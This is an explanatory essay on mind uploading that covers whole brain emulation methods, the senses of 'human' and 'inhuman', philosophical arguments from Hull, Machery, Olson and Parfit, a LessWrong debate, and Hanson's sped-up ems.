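# Whether an Uploaded or Speeded-Up Mind Is Still Human, and What "Inhuman" Means

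## What an upload would be, and what "human" and "inhuman" can mean

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Most writers on the subject envision doing this by whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Nobody has emulated a human brain. A mind produced this way is called an upload, or an "em" in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016).

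People have long disagreed about whether an upload would still be human. Some think a mind stops being human as soon as it no longer has a biological brain. Others think this happens only once the mind has changed enough, say by running a thousand times faster or by coming to understand things in ways no person does. Still others think an upload would always be human. They also tend to disagree about whether to call the result a variant of human thought, as many now describe autism, or a new kind of mind.

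Much of the disagreement over whether an upload is human is about words, though the words matter. Two people could agree on every fact about an upload and still give opposite answers, because one uses "human" to mean a member of the species *Homo sapiens* and the other uses it to mean someone who thinks and feels roughly as people do. "Inhuman" is more ambiguous, since it can be used either to describe something as not human or to accuse it of cruelty.

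### Scan, model, run

Later work takes its definitions from the roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The roadmap splits brain emulation into three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model.

With present methods, the scan requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought that emulation would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes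 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes).

A wiring map leaves out how the cells behave. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) notes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that it omits, among other things, the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. So the modeller needs a rule for how each type of cell changes state in response to its inputs. The simplest rule in common use adds up a neuron's inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and makes the neuron fire when the total passes a threshold. More detailed rules track the flow of ions through the cell membrane.

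The computer then applies these rules to all the cells at once, passes the results along the wiring, and repeats. For a brain the size of a mammal's, the tightest limits today are memory and the speed of the links between chips. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview, Hanson judged that scans, cell models and cheap computing all fall short for now but will probably be adequate within about a century.

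None of these steps requires a theory of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom require only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Similarly, an engineer can move a program to a new machine without understanding the program. So someone could build a working upload without knowing which features of a brain make its mind human.

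How detailed the model must be is an open question, and the answer affects what sort of mind would result. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some scale the smaller details stop mattering to the larger behaviour, and they concede that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists. *Everything and More*, an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, gives reasons for doubt. A belief is plausibly whatever plays the right role between perception, inference and action, so copying the wiring might preserve it. Motives and experiences, such as seeing something as green, are harder to preserve because they may depend on chemistry that the wiring map omits. A model that is too coarse could then keep a person's beliefs but lose some of the feelings that went with them. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) similarly expected that early models that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would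 probably go mad.

Complete wiring maps exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons. In September 2026 an international team published the map of a male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In humans it is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording lags behind mapping, and nobody has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Models of the worm reproduce some basic behaviours, and models of the fly predict how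 certain feeding and grooming circuits respond. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain also exist, but they use much-simplified cells and were run to test the hardware. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away".

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91 percent "behavior accuracy" for a virtual fly that ran on the wiring map, connection weights taken from synapse counts, labels for excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the leaky-bucket rule. Two weeks later Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded with a preprint on a project begun the previous December. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome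 models*, the team had attached a simulated *worm* connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, using deep reinforcement learning to map the worm's motor neurons onto the fly's legs. Eon had used the same method to join its own pieces, and its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceded that the result was not a full copy of a fly. Carboncopies, in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Mineault wrote more bluntly in September that "we have not uploaded flies". If a worm's wiring can drive a body that walks like a fly, then lifelike behaviour in a simulated fly or person is weak evidence about what sort of mind, if any, lies behind it.

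### A new substrate, a new speed, a new design

Sandberg and Bostrom guard against that mistake by separating simulation from emulation, and their definition is worth having in its exact form. Write x(t) for the complete state of a system at step t, I for its input and O for its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next and g is the rule that turns states into outputs. Another system simulates this one if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, its own rule of change is f, once one has matched its states one-to-one with the original's. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could follow the original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the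 copy's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

The same notation helps distinguish three changes that discussions of uploading often confuse. A new *substrate* changes what physically carries the state x, from neurons to chips, without changing f. A *speed-up* means running an upload faster than a biological brain without changing how its parts interact. In the equations, t counts steps, not seconds, so a computer that completes a thousand steps in the time a brain takes for one is still applying f. Sandberg and Bostrom accept an emulation as successful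 "possibly with a speed difference". *Augmentation* changes f or adds to x, for example by enlarging memory, adding a new sense or removing boredom.

Speed adds a complication. An upload that runs fast while connected to the ordinary world receives its input at the world's pace, so very little happens outside it between one step and the next. Its life would therefore be different even though its mind followed the same rule.

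In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) shows how easily the three changes are combined. He introduces uploading as a way to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems, and describes loading a scanned brain into a computer and "then enhancing the resulting processes". Someone who recoils from the outcome might be reacting to any one of these changes, and an argument against enhancement may not apply to a plain copy.

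### Four things "human" can mean

A being is human in the *biological* sense if it belongs to the species *Homo sapiens*. Membership has no degrees, so a newborn baby, a professor and a patient in a coma are equally human. The natural opposite is "non-human", which carries no judgement of worth.

Being human in the *psychological* sense means having the thoughts, feelings and motives typical of human beings, and it comes in degrees. Its opposite is "inhuman" used as a description, meaning not recognisable as human, as in "an inhuman howl" or, as a compliment, "inhuman patience".

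In philosophy, a *person* is a being of any species with the self-awareness and reason usually thought to ground full moral standing. John Locke distinguished person from species in the second edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1694). If people met a parrot that could reason and hold a conversation, he observed, they would call it a very intelligent parrot, not a man. They would still call a creature of their own shape a man even if it never showed more reason than a parrot. English has no exact opposite of *person* in this sense, but the closest is "less than human" when it means that somebody's interests do not count in full.

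Another sense of "human" is *humane*. English used the two words more or less interchangeably until the eighteenth century, and "inhuman" can still mean either "not human" or "not humane". In the second sense it means cruel or cold, lacking the fellow feeling expected of human beings. The European Convention on Human Rights uses this sense when it forbids "inhuman or degrading treatment", which members of *Homo sapiens* inflict on one another.

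| Sense of "human" | Matching sense of "inhuman" | What it would require of an upload | Change most likely to cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Non-human, with no judgement of worth | Membership of *Homo sapiens*, which on most accounts means descent by reproduction and a living body | New substrate |
| Psychological | Descriptive: not recognisable as human | Thoughts, feelings and motives within or near the human range, which takes a model detailed enough to preserve them | New design; speed is in dispute |
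| Person | Less than a full moral subject | Self-awareness and reason; many would add consciousness | New substrate, but only if it rules consciousness out |
| Humane | Evaluative: cruel or cold | Concern for others that shows in conduct | New design, for example the removal of sympathy |

An upload could meet some of these requirements and fail others. A faithful copy of a kind woman would plausibly be humane, a person, and human in its psychology, but its claim to belong to the species would be doubtful at best. A faithful copy of a torturer would differ from hers only in the last row. So the question "is it human?" can't be answered until someone says which row they mean, and once they do, several of the positions described at the start are compatible. Someone who says that humanity is lost with the biological brain may be talking about the top row, while someone who says it is never lost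 is talking about the second or third.

### Human, conscious, the same individual

An upload might be human in some sense without being conscious, and it might be a conscious human mind without being the person whose brain was scanned. Sandberg and Bostrom separate these questions in their list of success criteria. One criterion is a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without matching anyone in particular. Such an emulation could have a thoroughly human psychology without being anyone who ever lived. Another criterion requires the activity characteristic of one individual brain, and separate ones cover having subjective experience and being a true continuation of the original person.

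Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with devices that respond to every input just as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish abruptly with a single replacement, fade without the person noticing, or stay. He finds the first two hard to believe and concludes that a good enough functional copy would be conscious. He leaves open whether the copy would be the same person. A perfect twin would share his functional organisation and still be somebody else, so copying that organisation cannot guarantee survival. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive an upload that destroyed the brain, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

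Neither of his answers settles whether the upload is human. The replacement argument, if it works, works as well for a mouse.

### Whether there is a human nature to lose

People who deny that an upload would be human often think that human nature exists and that the upload would lack it, which is a deeper objection than any of the four rows expresses. Philosophers of biology disagree about what human nature is, and some doubt that it exists.

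David Hull, one of the doubters, argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that species have no essences. On his view, a species is a lineage of ancestors and descendants with a beginning and an end, and organisms belong to it because of their place in that lineage, whatever features they have. Traits that all humans share tend to occur in other animals too, and traits found only in humans tend to be missing in some people. If a trait were ever both universal and unique to humans, that would be a temporary fact about the population, since evolution needs variation to work on. Hull had already drawn a consequence that bears on copies in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). If animals evolved today that exactly resembled an extinct species, they would form a new species, because their origin would be different.

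By that standard an upload almost certainly falls outside *Homo sapiens*, however good the copy. A scan passes on no genes, nobody gives birth to the result, and the result cannot have children with anyone. One could count scanning as "descent" because the upload's causal history runs through a human brain, but that would stretch the term. If, as Hull argues, the species never had an essence, the upload has not lost one, and we can't infer anything about its mind from its exclusion. Hull also saw no reason why people should have to be essentially alike to have rights.

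Edouard Machery accepted that species lack essences but thought that human nature still exists. In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), he defined it as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Because the definition says "tend to", walking on two legs belongs to human nature even though some people cannot walk. A trait may also belong to it even if other animals have it. The belief that water is wet does not belong, although nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience. Critics have replied that the line between evolved and learned traits is hard to draw because both evolution and learning shape almost everything about a person.

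Under Machery's definition, a faithful emulation would keep much of the psychological part of human nature, including fear, attachment to kin, a capacity for language and an interest in what others think. It would lose or only imitate the bodily part, including growth, digestion and walking. An upload could therefore have more or less of human nature, which suits people who think humanity comes in degrees, but the definition gives them no cut-off. Machery's list describes what is typical of humans and is not a test for being one. A man born without fear is still human, and by the same reasoning a machine would not become human just by having most of the listed traits.

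Maria Kronfeldner, in *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), argues that the phrase "human nature" covers several concepts. A *classificatory* concept determines who belongs to the species, and she agrees with Hull that genealogy is the criterion. A *descriptive* concept refers to the traits that are typical of humans and stable over generations. An *explanatory* concept refers to whatever explains those traits and their recurrence, chiefly the developmental resources that humans inherit biologically.

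An upload would fail the genealogical test but could match much of the description. Under the explanatory heading, its typical traits would depend on a stored file and on whoever maintains it. A file is much easier to edit than genes and upbringing are to undo within a lifetime, so a new upload might closely resemble a human being without anything to keep it that way.

Kronfeldner's account seems the most useful of the three here. Every human being so far has had human ancestry, typical human traits and the inherited causes of those traits together, so people have never had to decide which of these the word "human" refers to. Uploading would separate them. Hull's and Machery's accounts each describe one of the three well, and a dispute in which one side relied on Hull's account and the other on Machery's could go on for a long time.

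### Likened to an animal, likened to a machine

Kronfeldner is also worried because talk of human nature has helped some people treat others as less than human. Psychologists call this dehumanisation, which means denying someone human qualities by likening them to an animal or a machine. Nick Haslam's review *Dehumanization* (2006) distinguishes these two forms based on the observation that people contrast humanity with both animals and machines.

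Humans stand out from animals for their civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity. To deny someone these traits is to see them as coarse, amoral, irrational or childlike. Humans stand out from machines for their emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness of mind, agency and depth. To deny someone these is to see them as inert, cold, rigid, passive, shallow and fungible, meaning replaceable by another of the same type. Haslam called the first form of denial animalistic and the second mechanistic.

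Few people would liken an upload to an animal, because it would talk and reason, and a fast one might do both better than the people around it. They would readily liken it to a machine, because it would run on one, and it would seem especially fungible if its owner could copy it overnight. But an upload's substrate doesn't establish its character or worth. Calling it cold, rigid and replaceable would take evidence that the emulation lost the warmth of the original. Haslam's scheme describes what observers attribute to others, and observers can be wrong. Psychologists have since used it to study how people rate autistic people, whose feelings others often misread.

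Observers could also make the opposite mistake. An emulation that had lost much of a person's emotional life might keep that person's manners, much as the virtual fly kept its walk when a worm's nervous system controlled it. Friends who found such an upload as warm as ever would be judging by its behavior. To find out whether it still felt that warmth, someone would have to check whether the model had preserved the brain processes that produced the feeling, and neuroscientists cannot yet describe those processes in any detail for most human feelings.

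## An exact copy: is humanity lost "by definition"?

In March 2013, in an introductions thread for newcomers on the web forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that people who become uploads have "already lost humanity by definition". Wei Dai, a computer engineer and a regular on the site, asked why. He said that as a high-fidelity upload he would still want roughly what he wanted before, and that someone who cared about humanity before the scan should probably still care about it afterwards.

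Several others joined the argument, which was about the simplest case, an exact copy that nobody speeds up or improves. If even this upload has lost its humanity, the move to a computer must be the reason.

### Hunger, thirst and fatigue

The participant who had made the claim (the sceptic, for short) answered by asking whether the copy would be a mind alone or a mind with a body and surroundings. The sceptic thought the usual proposal leaves out the body, so an upload would never feel hungry, thirsty or tired. The sceptic held that such needs mostly define people, and cited the psychologist Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs, which has food, water and sleep at the bottom. In the sceptic's view, a being that lacked these needs, or could satisfy them all from unlimited simulated supplies, would want different things from a human and so would not be one.

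Another participant doubted that bodily needs define modern people. Food and shelter may have dominated the goals of a hunter in Ice Age Alaska, but today we treat it as abnormal when fear of going without them takes over someone's life, and we spend money on therapy. If a middle-class student who has never gone short counts as psychologically human, an emulation with its simulated needs met should too. The sceptic replied that people spend only a few hours of the day thinking. The rest go to sleep, meals, drink, sex and exercise, and people work mainly to pay for such things for themselves and their families. The other participant answered that some people cannot eat or excrete normally because of illness and are no less human for it, and that paying a cloud-computing company instead of a landlord would not change much either.

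The sceptic's argument is weaker. Maslow himself held that once people satisfy a need, other needs drive them instead, so his pyramid supports the point about the student. Time spent is also a poor measure of what defines someone, since by that measure sleep would come first. And mice get hungry, thirsty and tired too, so these needs might distinguish humans from machines but not from other animals. At most, they are one requirement among several for being human.

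The sceptic has a point about the body, though. The student is not hungry now, but she can still feel hunger, and will if she misses lunch. A being that could never feel hunger would differ from her more than she differs from the Alaskan hunter. Signals from the body are also part of emotion. A racing heart, for example, is part of being afraid, so a mind that never received such signals might have odd emotions as well as no appetite.

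An exact copy of the brain would still have the capacity for hunger, because the scan would include the circuits that produce it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, leaving out the body changes the inputs I but not the rule f. Nobody knows what those circuits would do without signals from a stomach. The upload might never feel hungry, or it might feel hungry all the time. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap deals with this by simulating a body and an environment along with the brain. So whether an upload gets hungry depends on what its builders include.

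### Building in whatever makes us human

The most persistent reply came from a participant who called his imagined copy "Dave!upload" and was probably TheOtherDave, a frequent commenter on the site. He reduced the sceptic's reasoning to a formula in which X1 is whatever the upload lacks and X2 is whatever makes a person human. If X1 contains X2, the upload isn't human, "more or less tautologically". If every part of X2 is necessary for being human, even a partial overlap between X1 and X2 means the upload isn't human.

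The answer then depends on what X2 is and whether an upload has to lack it. Dave did not claim to know what it is. It might be hunger and fatigue, curiosity, boredom, or a careful balance of a thousand things, many of them unnamed. But he argued that if people care whether uploads are human, they should design uploads to have X2, whatever it turns out to be. He asked why the sceptic assumed they wouldn't.

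Engineers who don't know what X2 is can't check that a rough copy includes it. An exact copy largely avoids this problem if X2 is in the brain, because copying everything in the brain copies X2 too. But if X2 is having human parents, or being alive, no design could supply it, and Dave's advice would be useless.

### Simulated wood and simulated sums

The sceptic next argued that having the same experiences as a human does not make something a human, because belonging to a class takes more than behaving like its members. A simulated piece of wood may have the right texture and molecular structure, and even burn in the simulation, but it is not wood. In the same way, the sceptic said, software is at best a simulation of a human being.

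The comparison is old. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle observed that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched. In other LessWrong discussions, people have pointed out that simulated gold would not sell for the price of gold and that a computer model of photosynthesis does not produce sugar. One commenter who regularly simulated mobile phones and positioning systems noted that these simulations do not make calls or determine positions.

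The phones and positioning systems are weaker examples than the gold. A program that imitates a telephone places real calls once somebody connects it to a network, and many offices now use such programs instead of desk phones. Some satellite-navigation receivers do most of their processing in software and find real positions when they receive real signals. The commenter's simulations lacked a connection to the outside world, but calculation doesn't need one. If a laptop runs an exact simulation of a pocket calculator and someone enters 7 × 8, it gives the real answer, 56.

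Whether a simulated X is an X therefore depends on what makes something an X. Gold is a chemical element and wood is plant tissue, so nothing made of other materials can be gold or wood. Calculating is getting from inputs to outputs by suitable steps, so anything that can take those steps can calculate. The sceptic's analogy assumes that being human is like being wood. That is true in the biological sense of "human", but in the psychological sense being human may be more like calculating, and the analogy gives no reason to think otherwise.

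A defender of the wood analogy could answer that the laptop does not really calculate. Another LessWrong commenter argued that a computer contains only moving atoms, and that "computation" is a label observers apply to some of the movement. A person in pain, however, is in pain whether or not anyone observes it. This seems a fair objection to using the calculator as proof that a computer could feel anything. The calculator is still a counterexample to "it's simulated, so it isn't real" as a general rule, and anyone who wants to apply that rule to feelings needs a separate argument.

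Such an argument would have to defeat substrate-independence, the thesis that mental states can arise in many different materials. The LessWrong post *We are not living in a simulation* attacks this thesis directly. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, that a system with the right computational structures and processes can have conscious experiences, whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons one by one supports the thesis, while the post rejects it, and one side must be wrong about how the world works. Calling an upload's hunger "simulated hunger", as the sceptic does, assumes that the post is right. People who have lost an arm often feel real pain in the missing hand, so hunger probably doesn't require a real stomach, but this doesn't show whether it requires a living brain.

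One participant asked how anyone could tell that humanity had not already moved into a computer. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, argues against taking that possibility seriously, but he also notes Chalmers's view that virtual reality is genuine reality, in which chairs and tables still exist. If Chalmers is right and we have always lived in a simulation, then carpenters have only ever worked with simulated wood, and "wood" is the correct word for it. That would be a second exception to the sceptic's rule, but it would not cover an upload built next year, because people learned the word "human" from flesh-and-blood human beings before any upload existed.

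### Which steps could be false

Dave asked the sceptic whether the claim was a matter of definition. He accepted that software can't be a human being on some definitions, but said he didn't find those definitions useful for thinking about how an emulation would behave. He then asked whether a reliable simulation of a person, with reliable simulations of everything in X2, would reliably simulate wanting what a human wants. The sceptic answered that a simulation exact enough to have all the usual human limitations probably would.

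That was a large concession. The sceptic had begun by predicting that uploads would not want what humans want, and had partly based the prediction on their not being human. But no definition can settle what anything wants. When naturalists stopped classing whales as fish, the whales did not change their diet. Once the sceptic accepted that an exact copy would have human wants, the claim that it had lost its humanity told nobody how it would act. (Others in the thread worried that its wants might drift over the years, which is a doubt about time and not about copying.)

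| Step in the case for loss | What kind of step it is | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Humanity" means standard, unaltered humans | Stipulation | Nothing could make it false, though it may be a poor guide to what people care about |
| Uploads will not feel hunger, thirst or fatigue | Prediction about what engineers will build | A design with a simulated body and the brain circuits that respond to it |
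| Bodily needs define people | Stipulation, or a claim about what drives people | Evidence that well-fed people mostly pursue other things |
| An upload will not want what humans want | Prediction | An upload whose choices match the original's |
| A simulated human is no more human than simulated wood is wood | True of the species; for minds, a claim about what feelings require | A sound argument for substrate-independence |

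The stipulation in the top row is also unclear. The sceptic added that anything superior to a standard human would no longer be human, just as people today don't regard themselves as Neanderthals first and *Homo sapiens* second. But an exact copy is not superior to its original, so only the word "unaltered" could exclude it. Pacemakers and cochlear implants alter people too. The sceptic would need to explain why a change of material throughout makes someone no longer human when a change of material in the ear does not. The natural explanations appeal to life, feeling or ancestry, and these could be examined, but the sceptic leaves them out by saying "by definition".

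### Copy everyone, then kill everyone

The sceptic then tried a thought experiment. Suppose somebody simulates every human being in cyberspace and then kills all the people. The sceptic felt that humanity would still have perished, even if a piece of source code somewhere wanted the same things as the dead.

Dave said that source code nobody ever compiles might make no difference, but object code would make a huge one. Object code on a disk is as inert as source code, though, and what matters is whether a computer runs it. With that correction, his distinction is a good one. A stored file of a person has no desires. The sceptic is therefore right that nobody is left if the killer leaves only files, but running copies might be grieving for their originals.

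Others pointed to different losses. One said that backing people up doesn't make it any less heinous to murder them. Another said that all the flesh and bone would be lost, but the copies would still have some of the values, thoughts and dreams. A third asked whether the uploads could rebuild biological humans if they chose to, because if they couldn't, something would be permanently lost.

The scenario is horrifying mostly because of the murders, and our horror at them is a poor guide to whether the survivors are human. Suppose everyone on Earth had an identical twin on a distant planet, and somebody killed everyone on Earth. This would be the worst crime in history, and the twins' existence would not excuse it, but the twins would still be human. So a person can fully share the sceptic's reaction to the killing and still think the uploads are human.

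A version without murder is more revealing. Suppose everyone agrees to a harmless scan, lives to old age, and has no children. A century later only the uploads remain, and *Homo sapiens* has died out in the ordinary sense. Whether humanity has ended in any further sense depends on whether the uploads feel anything, and on how much of what people value about human life is biological. Dave said something similar about the original case. He said that some things survive and others don't, and that his verdict would depend on how much he valued each.

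### From 18 to 80

Dave then pointed out that growing old raises the same question. Between 18 and 80, a person loses some things and keeps others. Whether the 18-year-old has perished or has turned into the 80-year-old depends on how the ageing went and on what one valued about the 18-year-old. He said that people face such questions every day and mostly accept that they go on existing as long as certain key attributes do.

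The sceptic replied that losing any part of humanity was already unacceptable, and the exchange ended there. Taken literally, that standard rules out far more than uploading, since languages die, crafts disappear, and nobody alive today could live as the Alaskan hunter did. The sceptic may have meant only that people should never *choose* such a loss. That position is coherent, but it is about what people should do and leaves open whether an upload is human.

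TheOtherDave has described a smaller version of the comparison from his own life. He strongly disliked peppers before a stroke, and afterwards they tasted pretty good. The change startled him but did not trouble his sense of who he was, and he suspected the same would be true of a million other things. In the same discussion, he said he didn't think it would matter if he learned that he was already an upload and that a glitch had made him think better of the TV series *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* than the original Dave had.

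If he is right, a copy need not be exact to be good enough, and people who insist on perfect fidelity are asking more of a copy than they ask of their own brains. But a sense of self is not very reliable evidence here, because the stroke had changed the same brain that judged the change in taste unimportant. An upload that had lost something important might likewise report that all was well, because it had also lost whatever would have made it care about the loss.

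The comparison with ageing has another limit. An 18-year-old and the 80-year-old she becomes never exist at the same time, and a single living body connects them. If a scan spared the brain, the original and the upload could talk to each other. So ageing shows that a human being can lose a great deal and remain human, and even remain the same human, as long as the organism survives. The biological view is strongest on the separate question of what happens when the organism doesn't survive.

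### Can a human being travel as information?

The philosopher Eric Olson has long argued that each of us is an animal, a living human organism. His main argument uses the example of a woman sitting in a chair, thinking. A human animal is also in the chair. It has her brain, so it would be strange to say that it can't think. If she were something other than the animal, two beings would be thinking her thoughts, and she could never know which of them she was. It is simpler to conclude that she is the animal.

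In 2022 Olson applied this sort of reasoning to uploading. Transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from the limits of being human, believe uploading would move a person from a body to a computer. Olson questions whether transferring information could move a human being anywhere. An organism is a material thing, and sending a description of a material thing leaves the thing where it was. If a shipyard in Korea receives complete measurements of a ferry in Greece, it can build an identical ferry, but the original is still in Greece.

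Multiple copies make the difficulty worse. If the same file were run on two computers, two electronic people would wake with the woman's memories. She can't be both, because she is one person and they are two, and neither has a better claim to be her. But if she is neither of them, it is hard to see how she could have moved into the first computer just because nobody switched on the second.

This argument is better than the sceptic's because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines "human", but its starting point could be false. Some philosophers think that a person is whatever carries a certain memory and character forward, much as a novel survives the pulping of one edition. An animalist can agree that a novel survives this way, because it is a pattern of words, but reply that patterns don't think or get hungry, although things that have them may. If surgeons moved the thinking part of the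 woman's brain into another body, though, most people would say that she went with it. An animalist has to accept the awkward conclusion that she stayed behind and was only an organ donor.

If Olson is right, no human being ever becomes an upload, though the upload could still be human in its psychology, as a twin is. The animalist view also undermines the sceptic's original phrase, because neither the woman nor the upload would have lost their humanity. The woman was human until she died, and the upload was never a human animal.

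Olson then asks whether the procedure might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us to a computer. Derek Parfit described a test case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine scans a man on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, but the scan damages the man's heart, leaving him only days to live. He talks to the replica, who loves the man's wife, promises to look after the children, and will finish the book the man was writing. Parfit thought this was about as good for the man as ordinary survival, because what matters in survival is that somebody, not necessarily the man himself, continues his mental life in the right way.

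Many people in the man's position would still be afraid, and Parfit admitted that his view was hard to believe. How well an upload would serve someone probably depends on what she wants from the future. If she wants her children to have a mother who knows and loves them, a faithful upload might be one, as far as an upload can bring up children. If she wants to watch them grow up, an upload would give her that only if its watching were as good for her as her own.

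## The same mind run a thousand times faster

So far we have assumed that the copy runs at the same speed as the original brain. A computer could run it faster, and someone who accepts an exact copy as human may hesitate to call it human if it lives through eleven months while its family sleeps for a night.

Robin Hanson, who has written about uploaded minds for more than thirty years, expects most of them to run at about a thousand times human speed, and he still calls them human.

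### Why Hanson calls them human

In his 1994 article Hanson argued that an upload would have to act as if it had feelings, because it would act like the original brain, and that many people would therefore believe it had them. *The Age of Em* later described ems as robots with "recognizably human" brains. Hanson's main reason is that an em reproduces the pattern of signals in a particular person's brain, so it starts out with that person's habits of thought. In a talk on the book he added that somebody would have to persuade a new em that it was the em, because it would remember being the human until a moment earlier.

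His other reason is that nobody would know how to change ems very much. He assumes that an owner can start, stop, copy or erase an em, or alter its speed, but can make only limited tweaks to its mind. He therefore expects ems to keep all the major human capacities, though their interest in art, sex or parenthood might weaken. He calls them "psychologically humans", with mental traits near the human range, although employers would mostly copy unusually productive people.

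This claim uses "human" in the psychological sense. Hanson sets aside whether an em would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, objected on Econlib (2016) that the book is less neutral than this suggests. Caplan argued that if Hanson were really agnostic about whether ems are as human as we are, about half of the book would describe the lives of biological people during the age of em. He estimated that about 2 percent of it does.

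Hanson could reply that a forecaster writes about whoever does most of the work, and that his predictions about wages and cities are the same whether or not ems feel anything. That seems fair for those predictions. But he also claims that the em world does well if we count the creatures who find their lives worth living. A creature that feels nothing doesn't find its life worth living, so this claim requires ems to be human in more than their behaviour.

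### A day that lasts 2.7 years

Hanson uses the term "kilo-em" for an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a person. A kilo-em experiences a thousand seconds for every second of clock time.

| Event | By the clock | As a kilo-em experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| A friend says one word | 0.4 seconds | Nearly 7 minutes |
| A talk with an ordinary person | 10 minutes | About 7 days |
| A friend's night's sleep | 8 hours | 11 months |
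| A day | 24 hours | 2.7 years |
| A month | 30 days | 82 years |

A kilo-em finishes an eight-hour working day in 29 seconds. Hanson thinks an em could work usefully for perhaps a century before it became too set in its ways, and a kilo-em would finish that career in about five weeks.

Speed also limits how far apart uploads can be and still talk normally. People don't notice a delay in conversation if it is shorter than their reaction time, which is about a tenth of a second. For an upload running k times faster than a person, that tenth of a second lasts only 0.1/k seconds by the clock. Within that time a signal has to go out and a reply has to come back, and no signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second. So the greatest distance is

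d = (300,000 × 0.1/k) / 2 = 15,000/k kilometres.

At human speed, the limit is 15,000 kilometres, which covers most of the Earth. At 16 times human speed it is a little under 1,000 kilometres, and at a thousand times it is 15 kilometres. (Optical fibre slows light by about a third, which would cut this to 10 kilometres.) At a million times human speed, the fastest that Hanson thinks likely, the limit would be 15 metres. Trading computers already face a similar limit. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* pointed out that they decide so fast that they can't usefully consult similar machines more than a few kilometres away, because the market changes before the message arrives.

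This limit is one of Hanson's two reasons for picking a thousand. Faster ems would have to crowd closer together to work with one another. The other reason is that slower ems would find their jobs had changed soon after they trained for them, because he expects the em economy to double about every month. A kilo-em would experience that month as most of a century, so its world would seem more stable to it than ours does to us. The figure is a best guess in a scenario that contains many other guesses. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the interviewer Andy Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand.

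A fast mind that wanted a physical body would need a small one. Long limbs swing slowly, and lifting a full-sized arm would seem to a kilo-em to take several minutes. Hanson's rule is to shrink the body in proportion to the speed, so a kilo-em would be a millimetre or two tall. His 1994 example, an upload running at 260 times human speed, was 7 millimetres tall and used 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air. It might prefer to live underwater to keep cool. Gravity would also feel weak, and a kilo-em that tripped would have nearly twenty seconds of its own time before it hit the ground. Most ems would avoid these problems by living and working in virtual reality.

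### The same states in the same order

A short argument shows that speed alone changes nothing inside the mind, even though a tiny glowing body makes a kilo-em seem very unlike us.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the rule f determines an upload's next state from its present state and its input. Suppose somebody runs the same upload twice from the same starting state, once at human speed and once a thousand times faster. As long as both runs get the same input at each step, they go through the same states in the same order, because f doesn't depend on how long a step takes. A realistic model would probably include some random noise, which would make the two runs differ, but only as much as two runs at the same speed would.

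The argument requires the inputs to speed up by the same amount. An upload might live in a simulated town whose other residents are also uploads, all running on one computer. If an operator makes the computer run faster, the kettles boil sooner, the neighbours talk faster and the church clock speeds up, all by the same factor. Nobody in the town notices, because the residents go through the same mental states at either speed, and noticing would be a different state. If the faster speed made them less human, slowing the computer down again would make them more human without changing any of their thoughts or feelings, which is very hard to believe. Hanson makes the same point in his talk on *The Age of Em* when he calls fast and slow ems "exactly the same minds".

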